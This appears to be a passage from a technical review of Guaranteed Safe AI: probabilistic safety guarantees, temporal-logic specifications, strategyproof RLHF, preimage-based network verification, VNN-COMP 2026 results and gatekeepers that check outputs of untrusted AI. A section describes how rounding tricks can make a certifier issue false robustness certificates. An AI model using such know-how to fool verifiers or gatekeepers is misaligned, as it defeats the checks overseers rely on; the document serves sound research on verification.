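Assumptions about the distribution can make robust learning possible. Gourdeau and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. An algorithm can learn these rules robustly if inputs that differ in one bit have similar probabilities and the adversary's budget of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If the budget grows faster, robust learning fails even when all inputs are equally likely. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that requiring correctness throughout the ball may be "asking for too much".

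We can still prove that a particular trained network gives the same answer for every input near a particular image, but the theorem means that a general guarantee of learning to be correct near every typical input has to rest on assumptions about where the inputs come from. GS AI would state such assumptions in the world model.

### Three meanings of "safe with probability 1 − ε"

The group's work contains three kinds of probabilistic guarantee, which are easy to confuse because each can take the form "safe with probability at least 1 − ε".

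**Over the network's weights.** *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) defines safety for a set of inputs T and a set of acceptable outputs S as

P(fʷ(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T | data) ≥ 1 − ε

where the weights w are random. With ε = 0.01, at least 99% of the plausible networks, weighted by their probability given the data, have no bad input in T. The others might fail on every input. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), an independent paper, calls the pair of T and S a "safety specification", although it only relates inputs to outputs.

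**Over inputs.** Here the network is fixed and the input x is random:

P(f(x) ∈ S | x ∈ T) ≥ 1 − ε

If x is uniformly distributed, this is the proportion of T on which the network gives an acceptable output. It is useful when some inputs fail and an engineer wants to know how many. But an attacker can deliberately choose the inputs that fail, even if they make up only 1% of T.

**Over the environment's behaviour.** With a policy π acting in a world model M, the guarantee concerns whole runs of the system:

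P(the run satisfies φ | M, π) ≥ 1 − ε

Here φ might be "the car reaches its destination without hitting anybody". This is the input-outcome form that GS AI mainly needs.

No general rule converts one of these into another. If a network has an independent 1% chance of misreading each image, a journey with 500 readings has more than a 99% chance of at least one misreading. The journey may still be safe, because most single misreadings cause no crash, but a few at a dangerous crossing can be fatal. The group's reach-avoid bounds combine the first and third meanings. The Bayesian neural network serves as the world model, so uncertainty about its weights becomes uncertainty about what the environment will do.

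### Temporal logic

Kwiatkowska's group and the GS AI proposals are most similar in the language they use to specify outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which PRISM already uses, as one specification language, and Ammann plans to use probabilistic temporal-logic claims in ARIA's toolkit.

A related language, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a single run. Its formulas combine facts that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine", using "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators. X a means that a holds at the next step, F a that it holds now or later, and G a that it always holds. The formula a U b means that b eventually holds and a holds until then. A system that involves chance has many possible runs, so probabilistic LTL sets a threshold on the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

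Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, give an example about a robot in an office with a slippery floor:

P≥0.9 [F (coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9 [G ¬decoration]

In words, this means that with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually gets to the coffee and after that to the office, and with probability at least 0.9, it never touches the decoration. The two thresholds are separate, so if the two kinds of failure never happen in the same run, the robot can satisfy the formula and still do everything right only 80% of the time. To require both in the same run, the engineer has to put both conditions inside a single P.

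PCTL attaches a probability to every temporal operator, so it can't put one F directly inside another as the coffee formula does, but it can nest probabilities. For example, P≥0.99 [G P≥0.9 [F charged]] means that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot always stays in states where it has at least a 0.9 chance of eventually recharging.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer such specifications to an unbounded reward partly because a system can satisfy them completely. Once the robot meets its thresholds, the specification gives it no reason to go further. However, temporal logic only provides rules for combining terms such as "coffee" into formulas. The modeller defines "coffee" by marking the states in which the robot is at the machine, but nobody can mark all the states in which a chatbot's advice is harmful. A neural network could do the marking, which would make this a Level 4 specification,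 but the definition of safety would then include the network's mistakes.

### Learning formulas from examples

Writing formulas by hand is slow and error-prone, so Roy and colleagues built a tool, PriTL, that learns them. The user supplies Markov chains that model good and bad behaviour. A Markov chain is what remains of an MDP once a policy fixes the agent's choices. PriTL tries LTL formulas from shortest to longest and uses PRISM to compute each formula's probability in every chain. If the lowest probability among the good chains exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than a set tolerance, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. Otherwise it also tries combinations of formulas.

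Any formula that PriTL returns is true of all the good chains and false of all the bad ones. If a single probabilistic LTL formula within the search limits separates them, PriTL will find one of minimal size.

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on policies for crossing a slippery frozen lake with two campsites, a and b, and several holes. One test used ten good policies, trained by reinforcement learning to reach campsite a and avoid the holes, and ten bad ones, trained only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, PriTL returned the formula P>0.76 [G ¬hole], which means that the agent has a probability above 0.76 of never falling into a hole.

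This explains the difference between the two groups, but it would be a poor specification. It omits the campsite, which both groups were trained to reach, so an agent that never moves would satisfy the specification. The threshold of 0.76 is the midpoint between the values for the worst good policy and the best bad one, and nobody decided that a 24% risk of falling in was acceptable. In another test, the task was to visit a and then b. Even with larger samples, PriTL learned only that the agent should probably visit a and probably visit b, but not in which order.

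These gaps matter more if somebody then trains an agent to satisfy the learned formula. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. PriTL's formulas are short enough for people to audit, so the method is a small step towards Level 5. But somebody still has to sort the examples into good and bad, and PriTL needs an exact model of each example.

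### People who misreport what they want

Specifications can also come from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. If people disagree, some may exaggerate their preferences to get their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to prevent this.

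They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output. In one example, the first person cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Option A scores ½ on both features, and option B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both people answer honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's ¾. But if the first person pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, A's reported total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so B wins. The first person's actual reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

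A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods are not, and that with one of them a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options.

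Their own algorithm estimates each person's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. With k people, d features and n comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The loss in average reward is at most of the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), so it approaches zero as the number of people grows, provided the number of comparisons from each person grows much faster.

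These results require that the comparisons cover the possible policies well and that policies can achieve any combination of feature scores within the features' ranges. The example with A and B violates the second condition, because more of feature 1 means less of feature 2. Most disputes about acceptable risk involve such trade-offs, for instance between a car's speed and the safety of pedestrians, so this condition excludes much of what a safety specification has to settle.

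### Deliberation and harm

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications would help with the collective deliberation that their definition calls for, because regulators and the public could inspect and challenge them. They do not describe a procedure for this deliberation. Ammann wants ARIA's programme to develop one, drawing on social choice and mechanism design, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also use. Their algorithm could help combine opinions at the end of such a process, but it treats preferences as fixed, whereas people who deliberate may change their minds after hearing each other's reasons.

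Any such group would have to decide what counts as harm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on causal models, which contain equations for how each variable depends on others. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

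For example, suppose an AI system prescribes a drug that leaves a patient at 0.6, when another drug would have led to 0.9. The prescription caused harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5, even though the patient missed out on a better treatment. Much of the moral judgement therefore lies in choosing the default, which the definition leaves to whoever builds the model.

The definition also requires more than temporal logic can express about an ordinary MDP. Suppose a treatment kills two patients in a hundred who would otherwise have lived and saves two who would otherwise have died. The treatment does not change the probability of death, so a limit on the increase in deaths would allow it. Under the causal definition, with survival as the default, it harms the two patients it kills. Detecting this harm requires knowing what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.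 An MDP gives only the probabilities of what follows each action, and so does the formal world model of GS AI, unless its states include the hidden traits that determine how each patient responds.

Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". Kwiatkowska's group avoids the problem by specifying particular bad events in its models, such as a crash or a fall into a hole.

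## Verifiers: what is proved, about what, and at what scale

Given a world model and a specification, a verifier has to establish how far an AI system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

- Level 0: no quantitative guarantee.
- Level 1: ad hoc tests.
- Level 2: a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems.
- Level 3: tests that a program generates at random from templates.
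- Level 4: black-box fuzzing, in which a program looks for failures by adapting its inputs to the system's responses.
- Level 5: white-box fuzzing, in which the program also uses the system's internal states.
- Level 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever.
- Level 7: a search that would eventually cover every input and uses internal states to try the most suspicious ones first.
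- Level 8: a search with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered after a given time.
- Level 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero.
- Level 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts Level 8 and above as strong. It treats Level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

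Most of the Oxford group's methods aim at Level 9. Its robustness proofs, reach-avoid analyses and neuro-symbolic games all produce bounds that are conservative relative to the model. The search for small changes that make a network classify a red traffic light as green was testing, at about Level 4. The shield for robots in a crowd is hard to place because its guarantee is a long-run average. A high level doesn't make the proved property more useful. A Level 9 proof of local robustness, for example, still covers only a network's answers near one input.

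### Bounds, splits and preimages

A very small network is enough to explain how these proofs work. Its neurons apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

y = 0.8 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 0.6, and we want to prove that y ≥ 0.

Bound propagation carries ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. Both differences lie between −0.6 and 0.6, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.6, and y is at least 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6, or −0.4. This bound is correct but too low to prove the property, because it allows both ReLUs to equal 0.6 at once, when in fact one of them is always 0.

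Splitting removes the impossible case. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0, so y = 0.8 − (x₁ − x₂), which is at least 0.2. The other case is symmetric, so y ≥ 0.2 everywhere and the property holds. But a network with n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

Modern tools therefore compute tighter bounds before splitting. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). With z = x₁ − x₂, the lines for the two ReLUs are 0.5z + 0.3 and −0.5z + 0.3. They add to 0.6, which gives y ≥ 0.2 without splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate, so the tools have to split as well.

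If the inputs can go up to 1, the property fails, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y = −0.2. An ordinary verifier reports such a counterexample and stops, while quantitative verification measures the share of inputs for which the property holds. Here it holds when x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.8. This excludes two triangles in the corners of the input square, each with an area of 0.02, so the share is exactly 96%.

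The inputs that satisfy y ≥ 0 form the preimage of that condition. An under-approximation contains only inputs from the preimage but may miss some. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage but may include other inputs. On the larger square, the straight-line bounds give only y ≥ −0.2, so the under-approximation is empty at first. After one split the bounds are exact, and the under-approximation consists of two polytopes (regions with flat sides), each with an area of 0.48.

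### The group's preimage tools

Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and Kwiatkowska computed under-approximations of this kind in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023). *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added over-approximations and better rules for choosing splits. PREMAP repeatedly splits the region where the approximation is worst, and users can stop it at any time with a valid result. It can split on inputs, which works well when there are few of them, or on neurons, which is necessary for images.

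The table gives results for under-approximations. The target was to cover 90% of the preimage in the first two tasks and 75% in the others.

| Task | Inputs | Network | Share of preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 hidden neurons | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 4 | 21 hidden neurons | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 75.5% | 31 s |
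| Landing on the moon | 8 | 2 layers of 64 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 8 | 2 layers of 256 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Reading digits, noise of up to 0.09 on every pixel | 784 | 6 layers of 100 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Reading digits, any change to a central 4 × 4 patch | 784 | 6 layers of 100 | 42.7% | 514 s |

Approximation saves a lot of time, since an exact method took 53 minutes on the parking task and 106 minutes on collision avoidance. But the difficulty rises steeply. With noise of up to 0.06 on the digits, PREMAP covered the whole preimage in about three seconds.

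In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The new version, PREMAP2, prioritises splitting neurons whose straight-line bounds are loose. They tested it on 32 × 32-pixel images of traffic signs in which a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. PREMAP2 covered 90% of the preimage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP. The network had only four layers, but the first had 28,800 activations.

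For Bayesian neural networks, a verifier has to bound the output over ranges of both weights and inputs. In 2024, the group certified such networks on medical images, but only at a small scale.

Zhang and colleagues also used PREMAP for quantitative verification. In one scenario, a lunar lander is descending too fast and should fire its main engine. PREMAP took 429 seconds to verify that the network does so in at least 90% of the states in a given region. This result concerns the network's decisions and doesn't mean that 90% of landings succeed. The network may also select the right action in the remaining states, because the algorithm stops once it has verified the 90% target.

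Their proof that this method is sound assumes exact volumes, but the algorithm estimates volumes from random samples. The difference matters most when the reported share is 100%. On one digit problem, the leading verifier α,β-CROWN was still inconclusive after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took three seconds to find polytopes that covered the whole region "up to sampling error". A small uncovered region could still lie between the samples, so this result alone doesn't prove robustness. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks with 2,000 samples. The polytopes meet the Level 9 standard, but the percentages are closer to Level 8.

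### Network verification in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. PREMAP builds on the same bound-propagation method as α,β-CROWN, and one of its authors, Huan Zhang, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

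Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Dalrymple and colleagues had expected AI to take over much of the skilled work of verification, and here AI wrote a verifier that beat almost all the established ones.

A success rate of 94% doesn't mean that network verification is nearly solved. The participants vote on which problems count, and many of these involve small networks or tiny changes:

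- Almost a third of the problems concern classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. These classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, but the verifier checks only the small classifier.
- Another set concerns robustness to camera movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.
- The two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as large language models, have only two and three layers.
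- The largest network has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it.

The winner also solved only 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the problems, had deliberately included many hard cases.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied how this rounding affects a particularly fast kind of certificate. The method calculates a bound L on how quickly the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's can change with the input. If the gap at x is greater than Lε for every rival, no input within distance ε of x can change the decision. Other researchers have applied this approach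 to models with billions of parameters.

Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates only for distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but standard 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses much of the detail in its calculations.

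The altered classifier still got 98.33% of test images right, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 out of 10,000 at the usual distance of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. With a similar change to a classifier of colour photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

He solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the network's outputs and requiring a correspondingly larger gap. This still takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates except on the colour photographs.

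GS AI has to cope with malicious developers and untrustworthy AI systems, which could add a million to every neuron even though no ordinary developer would. Its verifiers therefore need to model the computer's arithmetic as well as the network's weights. Even VNN-COMP's organisers had to choose a fixed software version for checking counterexamples, because different implementations can classify the same borderline input differently.

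### Verifying a network or its outputs

The group mostly verifies a network or controller before anyone uses it, so that the result covers every input in some region. The shield for robots instead checks actions one at a time. GS AI also allows checking individual actions for AI systems that nobody has verified or even understands, and ARIA's gatekeeper would work this way.

If an AI system proposes the robot's two-move plan, for example, the verifier only has to multiply 0.97 by 0.97 and check whether the result is high enough. The amount of work depends on the plan and the world model, not on whether the planner has a hundred neurons or a trillion. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier, without having to analyse the language model, checks that both programs behave alike and that the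 new one is free of certain kinds of security flaw.

Checking outputs avoids the exponential number of splits, the special methods for each network architecture and the effects of rounding inside the AI system. But the verifier has to work out the consequences of each output, which makes the world model the main source of difficulty. For example, a car can safely accelerate only if it can still avoid a crash afterwards, whatever other drivers do. So the verifier has to look many steps ahead, and the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of road users. It also has to finish before the car needs to act, so the seven minutes PREMAP took on the lunar lander would be far too long. If the output is itself a neural network, such as a new controller, verifying it brings back the difficulties of verifying a network.

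Perception is a further difficulty because a gatekeeper can approve "continue at 30 km/h" only if it has the pedestrians' positions, which will usually come from a neural network. A collision is easier to specify than correct object detection, but proving that the car avoids collisions still requires some limit on the detector's errors. Verifying neural networks therefore remains useful even if the gatekeeper checks only outputs.

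A third option, which Tegmark and Omohundro propose, is to replace the network with ordinary code and verify the code instead. This is easy for the small example network, which computes 0.8 − |x₁ − x₂|, but nobody has a comparably simple program for recognising pedestrians. The approach is more promising for planners, controllers and conventional software.

### Proofs that others can check

Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to provide an "auditable proof certificate", which others can check without repeating the search for a proof. Certificates are especially useful between parties that don't trust each other, such as rival AI developers.

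Most network verifiers provide no such certificate. When a property holds, they report only that their search is complete. Others can rerun the tool, but a bug would probably produce the same wrong answer. In VNN-COMP, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network, but a tool that reports a proof supplies nothing and loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some of the test problems contain hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

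A proof-producing verifier also records why each case holds. For the example network on the smaller square, its certificate would list the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁, with the calculation that gives y ≥ 0.2 in each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. For larger networks, the list of cases can become very long. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. PREMAP could probably produce a similar certificate, because its bounds remain valid for every permitted setting of their parameters. Anyone with the splits and parameter settings could recompute the bounds without repeating the search.

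Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA favours neural certificates. A neural certificate is an additional network whose values prove something about how a system behaves over time. For example, suppose a quantity x starts between −1 and 1, halves at every step and must never reach 2 or −2. Let B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. This function meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
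- If B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step.

Together these conditions prove that x stays safe forever, although the check covers only one step ahead. The group's reach-avoid method instead works through a fixed number of steps. B can be found by any method, because a bad certificate fails the check.

However, the conditions have to hold for every state in question, so checking them is itself a network verification problem. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such problems, from control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12, confirming six certificates and refuting six. A third party would still have to trust the checking tool, unless the tool also produced a proof. The certificate also depends on the world model, so B proves nothing if x sometimes triples instead of halving.

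Proof assistants, which check every step of a mathematical argument, are another way to make results auditable. Murray used one called Rocq for his theory of rounding. AI tools helped him write the proofs, while he audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements. Ammann proposes a similar division of labour for verified software. But Murray's proofs cover his method and not the Python program he used to issue certificates, so the program's users still have to trust that he translated the method into code correctly.
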